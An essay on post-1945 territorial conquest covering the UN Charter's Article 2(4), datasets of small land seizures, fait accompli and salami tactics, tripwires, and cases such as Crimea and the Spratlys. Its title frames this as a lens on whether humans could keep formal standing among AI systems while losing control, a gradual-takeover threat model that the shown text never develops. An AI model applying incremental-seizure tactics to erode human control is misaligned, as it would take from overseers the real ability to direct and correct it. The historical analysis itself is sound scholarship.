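# Small land seizures and client states after 1945: what the territorial integrity norm left unprotected, and whether humans could keep formal standing among AI systems while losing control

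## The 1945 rule against taking territory

The territorial integrity norm is the shared expectation, dominant since 1945, that states may not use force to take territory from one another. In earlier centuries, European international law generally let a state keep land it had won in war. International law no longer allows this, and attempts to absorb entire countries have become very rare. But states still seize small pieces of their neighbours' land, and powerful states still control weaker ones without annexing them. Scholars define the norm differently, and whether it ever covered either practice depends partly on the definition.

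In a conquest attempt, one state uses troops to seize another's territory without consent, intending to keep it. In a whole-state conquest, the attacker intends to absorb the other state entirely. Annexation is a formal claim that the seized land now belongs to the state that took it. A state's army can hold a province for decades without the state making that claim, and lawyers call this occupation.

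When other states recognise an annexation, they accept the new owner's title as lawful; if they refuse, the occupier controls the land but has no title that other states accept. Latin American governments pressed for a general policy of refusing recognition from the nineteenth century on, and the United States adopted one in January 1932, after Japan had occupied Manchuria. Within weeks Japan set up a nominally independent state there, Manchukuo, which the United States refused to recognise. Japan defended Manchukuo as the product of local self-determination, while China called it a puppet. Manchukuo is an early case of a conqueror stopping short of annexation, arguably because annexation had become harder to defend.

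Lawyers still identify annexation by formal acts of state. *A Theory of Annexation* argues that this rewards governments for not declaring an annexation, because a state that holds on to land without proclaiming it as its own can escape the legal consequences.

In *The Return of Conquest?*, the political scientist Fazal (2022) uses the standard definition of a norm, from Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink: "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Here the actors are states. A norm need not be a law, but it is more than a habit, because states expect others to comply and object when they don't. A single breach does not prove that a norm doesn't exist. What violators say is part of the evidence, and Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, observes that almost all states, including Russia, still routinely voice support for territorial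 integrity as a principle.

Goettlich also argues that there were some restraints on conquest before the twentieth century. European empires took no colonial territory from each other between 1815 and 1914, although they conquered non-European peoples with great violence and kept fighting over land inside Europe. On this account, the prohibition after 1945 was new because it applied to every state.

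### What Article 2(4) protects

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, a 1945 treaty, prohibits members from using force, or threatening to use it, against any state's "territorial integrity or political independence". It also bans all other threats and uses of force that conflict with the UN's purposes. The Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council has authorised it.

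Article 2(4) protects both territorial integrity, which concerns the land and its borders, and political independence, which concerns who decides what the state does. It forbids a state to invade a neighbour, replace the cabinet and withdraw without moving the border, just as plainly as it forbids taking a valley and leaving the government alone. The wording ranks neither wrong above the other. Goettlich finds that later agreements, including the Helsinki Final Act and the charter of the Organization of African Unity, also give no clear support for treating annexation as worse than regime change, or than an invasion without annexation.

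The UN Charter does not define "territorial integrity", as UN Watercourses Convention's *Territorial integrity* points out. Elden (2005), in *Territorial integrity and the war on terror*, distinguishes two meanings that usually go together: that states should not seize each other's territory by force or promote secession or border changes there, and that a state is sovereign within its own borders. Under the second meaning, installing a government by force also violates territorial integrity, even if no border moves. According to Goettlich, separating the ban on annexation from the broader law was central to how the United States sought to legitimate its 2003 invasion of Iraq, which left Iraq's borders unchanged.

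Article 2(4) also does not mention title, meaning legal ownership of land. Atlantic Council's *All West Bank annexation proposals are illegal* follows a common reading that the article's ban on force makes annexation illegal too. But some uses of force are lawful, and the text does not settle whether a state that fights in self-defence may keep the land it captures. For some years after 1945, prominent lawyers thought it could. When the UN's International Law Commission drafted a code of offences in 1954, the only annexations it listed were those carried out by means contrary to international law.

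Newly independent states pushed to close this gap, since they had little say over which wars the great powers would call lawful. They largely succeeded in 1970 with the UN's Friendly Relations Declaration. It rules out acquiring another state's territory by force, whether or not the force was justified, and bars other states from recognising such an acquisition "as legal". The Syrian delegation objected to those two words because it feared that governments would withhold legal recognition but still accept the conqueror's actual control. Non-aligned states wanted a duty not to acknowledge that control either, but Western governments would not agree to one. The rule therefore denies a conqueror legal title but does much less about its control of the territory.

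Article 2(4) also does not cover every way of controlling another country. It prohibits force and threats of force, so a state that steers its neighbour through debt, party ties or a friendly security service may never violate it.

### Three definitions of the norm

Political scientists who study the norm have mostly focused on the territorial half of Article 2(4) and set aside the half on political independence. In *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, Zacher (2001) traced a marked decline in "coercive territorial revisionism" over the preceding half century. Goettlich quotes his definition of the norm as "the proscription that force should not be used to alter interstate boundaries". By this definition, taking an uninhabited island by force violates the norm as much as taking a province does, and what happens to the government is irrelevant.

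Fazal describes a norm against territorial conquest, meaning one state taking another's territory by force, and treats some violations as more serious than others. The article appeared a few weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and considered what Vladimir Putin might do. Installing a puppet regime in Kyiv would gravely harm Ukrainians, Fazal argued, but it would not challenge the norm itself, because Russian control would be indirect. Absorbing Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk with the world's acquiescence would weaken the norm without overturning it. Taking all of Ukraine would be a far more serious violation. But Fazal added that a limited violation might do more damage in the long run, if other states accepted it, than a major one they rejected.

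Atzili, in *Good Fences, Bad Neighbors*, prefers the term "border fixity", which the book's publisher defines as "the proscription of foreign conquest and the annexation of homeland territory". Borders are fixed only against force, and Arie Kacowicz, in his review in Van Evera, Kacowicz and colleagues (2012), *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 5*, notes that the concept allows peaceful changes of territory. The word "homeland" also makes the status of colonies doubtful. In 1961 India took Goa, on its western coast, from Portugal by force, and told the Security Council that there could be no question of aggression because Portugal held Goa only by right of conquest.

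The table applies each definition to the same set of acts. Some of the entries are inferences from the wording.

| Act | Zacher | Fazal | Atzili | Article 2(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing a whole state by force | Covered | Covered, the gravest case | Covered | Covered |
| Seizing a small piece of a state's homeland | Covered | Covered, a lesser breach | Covered | Covered |
| Seizing another state's colony | Covered | Covered | Doubtful | Disputed in the case of Goa |
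| Moving a border by free agreement | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Replacing a government by force, borders unchanged | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, as an attack on political independence |

A researcher who counts forcible border changes can therefore correctly report good compliance in a region where a lawyer would correctly find repeated violations of the Charter.

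### Whole states lost before and after 1945

The best evidence that something changed after 1945 is the survival of states. *State Death* (Fazal 2008) found that about half the countries on an 1816 world map no longer exist, yet few states have disappeared since 1945. From 1816 to 1945 the world lost a state every three years on average, when it had about a third as many states as now. At the same risk per state, today's world would lose roughly one a year. About a quarter of all states in that earlier period died violently, usually with an enemy army in the capital. States between two rivals were especially vulnerable, according to *State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004), because neither rival could credibly promise to leave them alone. However, about half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back.

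These figures cover more than conquest. Fazal defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state, which military occupation can cause without annexation. The American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq therefore count as violent state deaths, although the United States claimed no land in either country. Because the loss must be formal, a government that takes instructions from abroad but still signs its own treaties would seem to count as a surviving state.

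There is also a dispute about where the decline happened. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), which covers only the developing world, finds fewer deaths after 1945 only among what it calls territorial contenders, groups that hold territory without being recognised as sovereign states. It does not replicate the earlier finding for the developing world's sovereign states. If that result holds up, the improved odds of survival for recognised states may be largely confined to the developed world.

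In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) separates attempts to conquer entire states from attempts to seize parts of them, and finds that the latter remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Four attempts to conquer entire states stand out between 1945 and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. An American-led force under the UN flag drove it back, and the 1953 armistice left the two states divided close to the original line. North Vietnam defeated South Vietnam in April 1975 and merged the two countries the following year. Indonesia invaded East Timor, now Timor-Leste, in December 1975, days after a Timorese party had declared independence from Portugal. It annexed the territory in 1976 and governed it until 1999, but most states never recognised the annexation, and Timor-Leste became independent in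 2002. Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990 and declared it an Iraqi province. A coalition led by the United States expelled the Iraqi army early in 1991.

Of the four targets, only South Vietnam no longer exists, and only Kuwait was a member of the United Nations when it was attacked. The UN secretary-general at the time described the invasion of Kuwait as the first time since the organisation's founding that one member had tried to overpower and annex another completely. Korea and Vietnam were divided nations in which each government claimed to represent the whole country, and East Timor was a colony undergoing decolonisation. An attacker in such a place can claim to be finishing a civil war or dealing with the aftermath of colonial rule. Iraq also had a historical claim to Kuwait, but Kuwait was an established state and UN member, and the response was by far the most forceful since Korea.

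The count depends on what qualifies as a state. The Economist lists India's absorption of Goa in 1961 and of Sikkim in 1975 among the older examples of conquest. Both are harder to class as attacks on an independent state, because Goa was a colony and Sikkim, a small Himalayan kingdom, was already an Indian protectorate. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, a think tank, counts close to twenty conquests of all sizes under the UN Charter, including Tibet as the conquest of an entire nation. Its preliminary results suggest that the world does not reliably punish conquest. The Security Council or the General Assembly passed a condemning resolution in fewer than a third of the cases, and the conquests of Tibet and South Vietnam met with overwhelming acceptance. The center describes the choice of cases as perhaps the project's main methodological problem, so the exact fraction deserves little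 weight.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a fifth attempt to take a whole state if Putin meant to absorb the country. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) takes that view and calls the invasion an outlier for that reason. Good evidence supports this, including Putin's remark in 2008 that Ukraine was "not even a state". But an advance on Kyiv to install an obedient government would have looked much the same, and the advance failed within weeks, before Russia had to choose between annexing the country and controlling its government. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014, and in September 2022 it declared the annexation of four more Ukrainian regions, Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson, none of which it fully held. Whatever Russia's original aim, by then it had seized a very large part of Ukraine rather than the whole country.

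As of November 2025 the war was still going on, and a settlement that traded territory for peace was a real possibility. For Goettlich, the clearest sign that the absolute ban has eroded would be other states widely accepting the conquered land as Russian. A ceasefire could also leave Russian troops where they are while most governments continue to treat the land as Ukrainian. Russia would then control the land without holding title to it, roughly as Indonesia did in East Timor for more than two decades.

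Attempts to take whole states make up a small part of the conquest since 1945. Altman's later book covers 175 conquest attempts of every size between 1918 and 2024 and finds that small, targeted seizures persisted while large ones waned, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). Lists of conquests are also a poor guide to which states govern themselves. The Soviet Union installed a new government in Budapest in 1956 but claimed no Hungarian territory. Vietnam likewise set up a government of its choosing when it invaded Cambodia in 1978, and claimed only a cluster of disputed islands in the Gulf of Thailand.

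## How often states have seized parts of other states since 1945

Altman counts 65 attempts to seize part of another state between 1945 and 2018, slightly less than one a year. Earlier political scientists had counted no or almost no conquests since the mid-1970s. Some of the difference comes from cases missing from earlier lists, but much of it comes from four decisions about what to count.

### The consensus before Altman

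By the 2010s many scholars accepted Zacher's conclusion that states had largely stopped changing borders by force. Gary Goertz, Paul Diehl and Alexandru Balas made it central to a general account of peace in *The Puzzle of Peace* (2016). According to Flaherty's *New Book Moves Beyond Defining Peace as the Absence of War*, they argue that territorial conflict had been by far the greatest source of war between states, and that peace spread after 1945 because new norms ruled out settling it by force. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker counted no major border changes by invasion since 1975. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Fazal still described the preceding decades as a time with "a main cause of war largely consigned to history".

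In *The Internationalists*, the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro credit the decline in conquest to the Kellogg-Briand Pact, a 1928 treaty renouncing war. According to a review on the history website Bunk, they found that a war of conquest occurred every ten months on average from 1816 to 1928, and every four years over the past seven decades. Those rates imply about 135 such wars in the earlier period and 17 or 18 in the later one. Altman counts 69 conquest attempts in roughly the same recent decades, including attempts on whole states as well as parts.

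### What Altman counted

Altman's dataset, Modern Conquest, lists 151 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2018. Of the attempts since 1945, four aimed at whole states and 65 at parts of states. The dataset includes attempts even if they failed, killed no one, or produced a result that other governments didn't accept. The targets range in size from sandbanks to whole countries.

That leaves 82 attempts from 1918 to 1945, or about three a year. So even by Altman's figures, conquest became much rarer after 1945. He disagrees with the earlier scholars about how much attempts to seize parts of states declined.

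Altman's 2026 book lists 175 attempts up to 2024, 24 more than the earlier 151. The six extra years probably don't account for all 24, since that would mean four attempts a year, a faster pace than in the period that included the Second World War. The book presumably also adds older cases. If so, the figure of 65 since 1945 is more likely to be too low than too high.

Any such list depends on judging what governments intended. Armies cross borders to punish a neighbour, chase rebels or gain something to bargain with, and a government may not know at the start whether it means to stay. Israel held a strip of southern Lebanon until 2000 without claiming it as its own. If it never meant to keep the strip, the occupation was not a conquest attempt by this definition, even though the Lebanese living there were under foreign military control. Small islands are hard to classify for a different reason,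 because two or three states may claim the same reef and none may have had anyone on it before the troops landed.

### Four coding choices

The narrowest approach counts only attempts to seize whole states. A state's disappearance is hard to overlook and is a very serious political loss. But only four of Altman's 69 cases since 1945 qualify, and only one of those, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, came after 1975. Researchers can learn a good deal from this count about whether states survive, but almost nothing about whether their borders are safe.

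Other researchers count only successful seizures, often without meaning to, because they start from a list of territorial changes and a failed invasion changes no territory. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, but Britain went to war and retook them within about ten weeks, so a list of lasting transfers omits the seizure. Leaving out failures is reasonable in a study of how the map changed, but it discards about half the evidence in a study of a rule against using force, because a government that tries to take a province and fails has still broken the rule. The political scientist Paul Hensel and his co-authors saw this problem well before Altman. Their paper *Territorial Integrity Treaties, Uti Possidetis, and Armed Conflict over Territory*, first presented in 2003, reports that successful acquisition of territory by force had become much less frequent, but that attempts were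 still numerous.

A count limited to recognised changes is more misleading. Hathaway and Shapiro compare the number of territorial conquests that other states accepted in three periods. According to the historian Nicholas Mulder's summary in Humanity's *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, the number was very high from 1816 to 1928, lower from 1929 to 1948, and almost nil from 1948 to 2014. But governments after 1945 increasingly refused to recognise conquests as a matter of policy. If they refused every time, this count would fall to zero even if armies seized land as often as before. It measures how other states respond to conquest and is weak evidence of how often conquest happens. Turkey, for example, has kept troops in northern Cyprus since 1974, and no other government recognises the state there. Recognition can also come decades late and from one government at a time, as when the United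 States accepted Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights in 2019, 52 years after Israel captured them.

The last choice is to count only violent cases. The Correlates of War project, the source of much of the data in this field, defines a war as a conflict between states with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. Other lists use a threshold of 25 deaths. Both thresholds leave out seizures that meet no resistance, and an attacker who wants land without a war will look for chances to make such seizures. In early 1995, China took Mischief Reef, in a part of the South China Sea that the Philippines also claims, without a shot being fired. Filipino fishermen and officials found Chinese structures already there.

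The table applies the four choices to six well-known cases. The entries do not come from any one dataset. "In" means a researcher using that criterion would count the case.

| Case | Whole states only | Successes only | Recognised changes only | At least 25 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Paracel Islands, taken by China from South Vietnam, 1974 | Out | In | Out | In |
| South Vietnam, taken by North Vietnam, 1975 | In | In | In | In |
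| Falkland Islands, taken by Argentina from Britain, 1982 | Out | Out | Out | In |
| Kuwait, taken by Iraq, 1990 | In | Out | Out | In |
| Mischief Reef, taken by China, 1995 | Out | In | Out | Out |
| Crimea, taken by Russia from Ukraine, 2014 | Out | In | Out | Out |

Only South Vietnam passes all four tests. Researchers commonly apply two or three of them together, and could then report in good faith that there was very little conquest after 1975.

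### How Crimea disappears

Crimea shows how much a count can miss. In late February 2014 Russian soldiers without insignia took over the regional parliament and surrounded Ukrainian bases. Russia held a referendum under occupation on 16 March and annexed the peninsula two days later. Ukraine, whose new government was a few weeks old, withdrew its forces. The seizure brought more than two million people under Russian rule with only a handful of deaths.

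Crimea, the largest seizure of territory in Europe between the end of the Second World War and 2022, would appear only in a count of successful seizures, as Mischief Reef does. A count of attempts to take whole states would omit it because Ukraine still existed, and a count of recognised changes would omit it because only a few governments, such as those of Syria and North Korea, accepted the annexation. A list of wars would also leave it out because few people died, though it would include the much bloodier fighting that began that spring in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine.

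The Economist uses Correlates of War data on territorial change, rather than the project's list of wars, and reports no large conquest between the late 1970s and Russia's seizure of Crimea. Zacher and Pinker had said nearly the same about the decades they could observe. The finding does not show how many small conquests took place in those years, because the word "large" excludes them, much as a death threshold or a recognition requirement excludes cases from other counts.

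### How seizures end

About half of the attempts since 1945 to seize part of a state have succeeded, about the same share as before. One would expect a lower share if other states had become much better at reversing conquests. The attacker lost the territory within ten years in only five of the 34 successful conquests since 1945, so roughly two in five attempts ended with the attacker in lasting possession.

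This success rate covers only the seizures that leaders chose to attempt. Those who expect to lose mostly don't try, so the rate doesn't give the odds for every government that considers a seizure. A state might have almost no chance of holding a neighbour's second city and an excellent chance of holding an undefended ridge, and only the ridge would appear in the data. If attackers had become more cautious after 1945, their success rate could stay at half even though conquest in general had become harder. The steady rate does show that the remaining attempts were not hopeless gambles by leaders unaware that the rules had changed.

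Outsiders rarely fight for the victim. Altman examines 63 attempts since 1945 that opened a confrontation and finds that third parties fired shots on the victim's behalf in five. The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait is the best-remembered case, but it is far from typical. Governments that object to a seizure usually stop at protests, non-recognition and perhaps sanctions.

"Fired shots" is a demanding test. Western governments have armed Ukraine, trained its soldiers, funded its government and tried to cripple Russia's economy, but as The Economist noted in 2022, they had not sent forces to fight. Altman's measure would count this as no intervention. The low figure also has the same selection problem as the success rate. Attackers prefer targets that no outside power will defend, so the threat of intervention may have prevented seizures that would otherwise be in the data. Five in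 63 is a fair estimate of a victim's chance of armed help once the troops have arrived, but it doesn't measure how often fear of an American or British response kept governments from sending troops in the first place.

### Seizures and wars

Earlier scholars often studied conquest by looking at what happened to territory when wars ended. Zacher's best-known statistic is that about 80 percent of wars over territory before 1945 ended with land changing hands, compared with 30 percent after 1945. Altman reworked the later figure and got 59 percent, which still shows a decline, but one less than half as large.

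One problem is that there are few such wars, so reclassifying a handful of them changes the percentage a lot. Another, which better coding would not fix, is that the measure leaves out land taken without a war, so it can fall when attackers get better at avoiding war. Suppose that in one period there are ten seizures, all ten lead to war, and eight succeed. The share of territorial wars that end with land changing hands is 80 percent. In the next period, eight of ten seizures succeed again, but five of the victims give up the land without a fight. Only five seizures now lead to war, and the attacker keeps the land in three of them. The share has dropped to 60 percent, although conquest is as common and as successful as before.

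Altman also looked at how wars began. Nine of the 18 wars between states from 1976 to 2006 began with a conquest attempt, though on the earlier view conquest had virtually ended in this period. Argentina's landing in the Falklands started one of these wars, and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait started another. A third began in May 1998, when Eritrean troops occupied Badme, a small border village under Ethiopian administration. A fourth began in 1999, when Pakistani soldiers and fighters were found to have occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir.

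The nine wars show that seizures remained a major cause of war between states, perhaps the leading one. Far fewer than half of all seizures lead to war, and the proportion varies with what the attacker takes. New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"* attributes many of the wars since 1945 to miscalculation by attackers who expected to take the territory without a war. The usual example is Argentina's government in 1982, which seems to have thought that Britain would protest, negotiate and eventually accept the loss.

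### What survives of the older view

Zacher and those who followed him described a real change. The best evidence for it comes from counting people instead of events, and doesn't depend on ignoring Altman's cases. By The Economist's calculation, perhaps 1 percent of the world's population came under new rulers through conquest in a typical decade between 1850 and 1940. In the 40 years before 2022, leaving out Ukraine, the figure was about 0.001 percent, or fewer than 100,000 people. Nearly all of them lived in areas that Armenia and Azerbaijan had long disputed and fought over in 2020.

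Leaving out Ukraine greatly lowers the number of people affected, since Crimea alone had more than twenty times as many inhabitants as all the other places combined. But even with Ukraine included, the share of humanity affected is much smaller than it was in the earlier period. A generous estimate for the population of the Ukrainian land that Russia holds is ten million, which is about an eighth of 1 percent of humanity over four decades, compared with 1 percent in each decade of the earlier period.

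Altman's own data also show a decline once small islands and unpopulated areas are left out. The Economist finds that, without them, violent attempts to take territory fell from roughly one a year after the First World War to almost none. If "conquest" means an army taking over a place where people live, one could reasonably say that it had nearly disappeared before 2014.

The decline is steeper relative to the number of states. There were a little over sixty states between the world wars, and there have been more than twice as many on average since 1945. More states means more governments that could attack and more borders to attack across, so even a constant number of seizures would be a falling rate. On Altman's totals, attempts per year fell to about a third of their earlier level, and attempts per state per year fell to around a seventh. These rough figures overstate the decline somewhat,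 because the earlier total includes the Second World War and attempts on whole states. Forcible border changes between independent states have also declined relative to the number of neighbouring pairs. In 2025 about four-fifths of neighbouring pairs had either never had a territorial dispute or had settled their last one at least twenty years earlier, while 24 pairs had an active dispute that had turned military within the previous twenty years.

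The adjusted rate is the right one for a government wondering how likely it is to lose land. It is less useful for estimating how often the world will face a crisis over a seizure, since peaceful borders elsewhere don't make a crisis in one place less dangerous. Counting inhabitants has a similar weakness, because some small seizures have led to very large losses of life. The war that followed the occupation of Badme killed tens of thousands of soldiers over a place whose population would add almost nothing to a global total.

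The size of the decline also depends on where the comparison starts. Hathaway and Shapiro's first period runs from 1816 to 1928, so it includes the colonial conquests of the late nineteenth century. According to Humanity, imperial powers took about 6 million square kilometres in the 1870s, nearly 9 million in the 1880s and over 7 million in the 1890s, which makes almost any later period look peaceful by comparison. The area taken had already fallen back to its 1820s level by the 1920s, two decades before the UN Charter.

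Mulder finds 17 transfers and four exchanges of territory worldwide between March 1921 and April 1928, the seven years before the Kellogg-Briand Pact. Only two involved force. The United States annexed Kingman Reef, an uninhabited shoal in the Pacific, in 1922, and Lithuania took the Klaipėda region on the Baltic in 1923. Together they covered about 2,850 square kilometres. Like the later lists, this one can be criticised for including only changes that took effect. It leaves out Greece's war to keep a large part of western Anatolia, which ended in defeat in September 1922.

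Even so, by the standards of the earlier consensus, the 1920s were close to free of conquest, and a scholar in 1928 could have published a graph like the one Pinker published in 2011. Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931. Large conquests were also rare after the mid-1970s. That period lasted much longer, nearly four decades, and covered far more states, so it is much better evidence of a lasting change. But states went on taking reefs, ridges and border villages from each other throughout it.

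## How a small seizure succeeds

In most of these seizures, a government takes a limited gain without permission, hoping the victim will accept the loss rather than fight. Political scientists call this a fait accompli, French for "accomplished fact". *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018) explains the idea with a robbery. An armed criminal meets a wealthy man holding his wallet. The criminal could shoot him and take the wallet, which is brute force, or demand the wallet and threaten to shoot, which is coercion. In a fait accompli, the criminal grabs the wallet and bets that the man won't attack to get it back.

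Russia had the same options over Crimea in 2014. It could have used brute force, defeating the Ukrainian army and dictating terms. Altman's example of brute force is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Russia could also have used coercion, demanding the peninsula under threat of attack. Altman's example of coercion is the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderland that Czechoslovakia gave up in 1938 under threat of war. Instead, Russia took Crimea and bet that neither Ukraine nor NATO would try to take it back.

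Brute force requires an army that can beat the other side's, and coercion requires a threat that the victim believes. A fait accompli requires neither, because once the attacker's troops are in place, the victim has to decide whether to start a war. The attacker does need some credibility afterwards, to persuade the victim that it would defend what it took. The method works only for limited aims, since no government will quietly accept the loss of its capital.

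In *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017), Altman counts 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a publicly declared threat led a state to give up territory.

The comparison is somewhat biased against coercion. It counts a land grab whenever troops take the land, even if they lose it weeks later, but counts a threat only if it works. About half of land grabs fail, so a fairer comparison would be roughly 56 to 13. The comparison also leaves out private threats. A government that gives up an island after a quiet warning may leave no public record of why, but it would take dozens of these secret cessions to overturn the result.

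### Salami tactics

A state uses salami tactics when it makes a series of gains that are each too small to justify a war. The name comes from the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who used it for eliminating rival parties slice by slice in the 1940s. A fait accompli may be a single act, but the Spratly Islands, a group of reefs and islets in the South China Sea, have seen a long series of them. *What the History of Modern Conquest Tells Us* (Altman 2020) reports that China, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam have each occupied features there since the 1970s, with only one major instance of fighting, in 1988.

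A calculation with invented numbers shows why taking land in small slices works. Suppose a victim fights only when its chance of retaking the land, multiplied by the land's value, exceeds its expected losses from the war. If the chance is 0.6 and the losses are 30, it fights only for land worth more than 50. An attacker can therefore take a larger territory without a war if each slice is worth less than 50 and the victim judges each seizure separately.

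| What the victim believes is at stake | Value | Value × 0.6 | Does it fight at a cost of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slice | 10 | 6 | No |
| Six slices, taken in a single seizure | 60 | 36 | Yes |
| The first slice, treated as the start of six | 60 | 36 | Yes |
| The second slice and the four still to come | 50 | 30 | No, it only breaks even |

An attacker that took all the land at once would face a war. If it takes the same land in six slices, the victim gives up each one without fighting and ends up with a loss it would have fought to prevent.

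By the sixth slice, the victim has lost land worth 60 in total. If it still doesn't fight to recover everything, older losses must have become harder to reverse, because the occupier has built bunkers and roads and other governments have got used to the new line. If the chance of recovering the first five slices has dropped to 0.2, the victim could expect a war to recover land worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 50, or 16, which is far too little to justify fighting. Where old losses stay easy to reverse, salami tactics should eventually fail.

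A far-sighted victim would treat the first slice as the start of six and fight at once, because after one unrecoverable loss the remaining land is worth only 50. But it would have to be confident that the attacker will continue. Suppose the attacker will either stop after one slice or take all six, and the victim puts the chance that it takes all six at *q*. Giving up the first slice then means an expected loss of 10 + 50*q*, which exceeds 50 only if *q* is above 0.8. A government that thinks further seizures are 75 percent likely will still let the first slice go.

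The victim could announce in advance that it would fight for any slice of territory, however small. If the attacker believed this, there would be no seizures and no war. But the attacker can work out that once its troops have landed, the victim must either fight a war, losing 30 for an expected gain of 6, or make an exception and promise to be firm next time. The attacker will also insist that it wants nothing more, whether or not this is true. Governments try to make their threats to fight believable by publicly staking their reputation on them, or by stationing soldiers where an attacker would have to kill them.

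The attacker would like to take land worth just under 50, but it too has to guess how another government values the land and rates its own chances in a war. *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* (Colas 2022) compares disputed territory to a property market in which each side tries to read and influence the other's valuation. Colas, a US Army officer, thinks even tedious historical claims to a reef or a province are useful because they show that a government cares about the place, though they rarely convince foreigners.

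### What predicts a war

According to Altman, seizing empty land is less likely to provoke violence than seizing land where people live. The threshold calculation would predict this if governments value land largely for the people on it. Attackers also seem to have learned to avoid garrisons. Since about 1990, most land grabs have taken only undefended areas and bypassed the defender's positions. Only about one in three seizures of this kind causes any deaths.

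This pattern can't prove that a garrison makes war more likely once a seizure begins. States put soldiers in places they care about, and they would be more willing to fight for those places even without a garrison. Attackers also choose their targets. A government that sends troops against a defended town has probably already accepted the risk of war, while one that wants to avoid war looks for undefended land. Garrisons may still have some effect of their own, since it is hard to take a defended post without shooting someone. To measure that effect, a researcher would need to compare similar places where the presence of troops varied for unrelated reasons.

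Garrisons may still be a good idea even if attempts to seize garrisoned places often lead to war. If soldiers deter most attackers, those who come anyway will be unusually determined, so a high share of the attempts will lead to war.

A tripwire is a garrison too small to hold the territory. It is meant to deter attack because its soldiers' deaths would make it very hard for their government to back down. In the threshold illustration, a reef worth 10 might become worth 60 once twenty soldiers had died defending it. The standard example is West Berlin during the Cold War, where about 12,000 American, British and French troops were stationed deep inside East Germany. They were too few to stop a Soviet assault, but the Soviets would have had to kill them to take the city.

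Altman thinks tripwires are often the best tool against a fait accompli, and much more reliable than a clear public declaration. He calls it a serious vulnerability that Japan has no tripwire on the Senkakus, uninhabited islands that it controls and China claims. But landing troops on a disputed island can be a provocation, or even a fait accompli itself. An ally may also decide that the island isn't worth the risk to its troops. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast are more sceptical, arguing in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that small forces rarely deter, because they can't prevent a quick seizure and because governments don't always go to war when a few of their soldiers die.

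### Islands and unclear borders

*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman 2015) finds that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, either an ill-defined stretch of border or an island between two countries. To deter a neighbour, a government has to say which line the neighbour must not cross. Where the two sides disagree about the line, the neighbour can advance its troops and claim they never left its own territory. Outsiders then have trouble telling who broke the rule, and the victim's public may be unsure what it has lost.

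The two-thirds figure needs some caution, because unclear borders also produce more disputes, so we would expect most seizures to happen there anyway. Altman's further claim, that grey areas make it easier to gain land without a war, matters more here, and the record on islands supports it. By 2018 Altman had counted 36 island seizures over the previous century. Only one, in the Falklands, had started a war, and no third party had ever fired a shot for the victim. This is probably partly because many of the islands were empty. Altman also warns that China could take positions in the Spratlys without firing a shot during the few days when storms have forced the occupants to evacuate.

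An unclear border can allow small seizures on land, as it has between China and India. In May 2020 Chinese troops occupied and fortified several disputed positions in Ladakh, a high desert region in the Himalayas. A 1996 agreement forbids shooting there, so when Indian soldiers tried to remove Chinese tents in the Galwan Valley on 15 June, the two sides fought with clubs and stones instead of opening fire. Twenty Indian soldiers died.

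Altman reviewed India's options that July and found most of them poor. Diplomacy alone usually fails to remove an occupier, threats rarely work, and an assault on fortified positions at that altitude would have meant heavy losses. He suggested that India might instead advance elsewhere along the border, where there were no Chinese troops, and present China with the same dilemma. Vietnam had done something similar in 1988, when it occupied several other reefs after losing a skirmish with China in the Spratlys. When Greek marines landed on an Aegean islet in 1996, Turkey put troops on the islet next to it, and both sides then withdrew. Seven weeks after Altman's article appeared, Indian soldiers occupied heights south of Pangong Lake, one of the places where China had advanced. The two armies pulled back from the lake in February 2021, though the wider standoff lasted much longer.

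### Gambles that paid off

Iran landed troops on Abu Musa, an island near the mouth of the Persian Gulf, on 30 November 1971. Britain was about to end its protection of the small Gulf sheikhdoms, and two days later most of them formed the United Arab Emirates. Abu Musa is a mixed case of seizure and coercion, because the ruler of Sharjah had already agreed under pressure to let Iran occupy part of the island, with neither side giving up its claim. The same day, Iran took two smaller islands, the Greater and Lesser Tunbs, from a ruler who had refused any deal, and a few people died there. Britain was still formally responsible for defending the islands but did not intervene, and the new federation could not. Iran still held all three islands fifty years later.

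In January 1974, South Vietnam fought China to keep its part of the Paracel Islands and lost. South Vietnam held the western islands and China the eastern ones. When South Vietnam found Chinese parties on islands it claimed, it sent warships and landed soldiers to remove them. China sank one ship, damaged others, and took the remaining western islands the next day. The United States, South Vietnam's patron, declined to help. Dozens of sailors and soldiers died, but the battle did not lead to a wider war because South Vietnam was already fighting for its survival on the mainland and could not sustain another front.

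Crimea was an unlikely place to take without a war because it had large cities and thousands of Ukrainian troops. War on the Rocks treats it as an outlier among such seizures because of its size. Colas puts Ukraine's losses at 10,000 square miles of territory and nearly all of its navy, with a single Ukrainian casualty. Russia had two advantages few attackers have. A treaty already allowed it to base its Black Sea Fleet and thousands of troops on the peninsula, so much of the invading force was there before the crisis began. Ukraine's president had also fled days earlier, leaving an interim government that was unsure of its own army and police.

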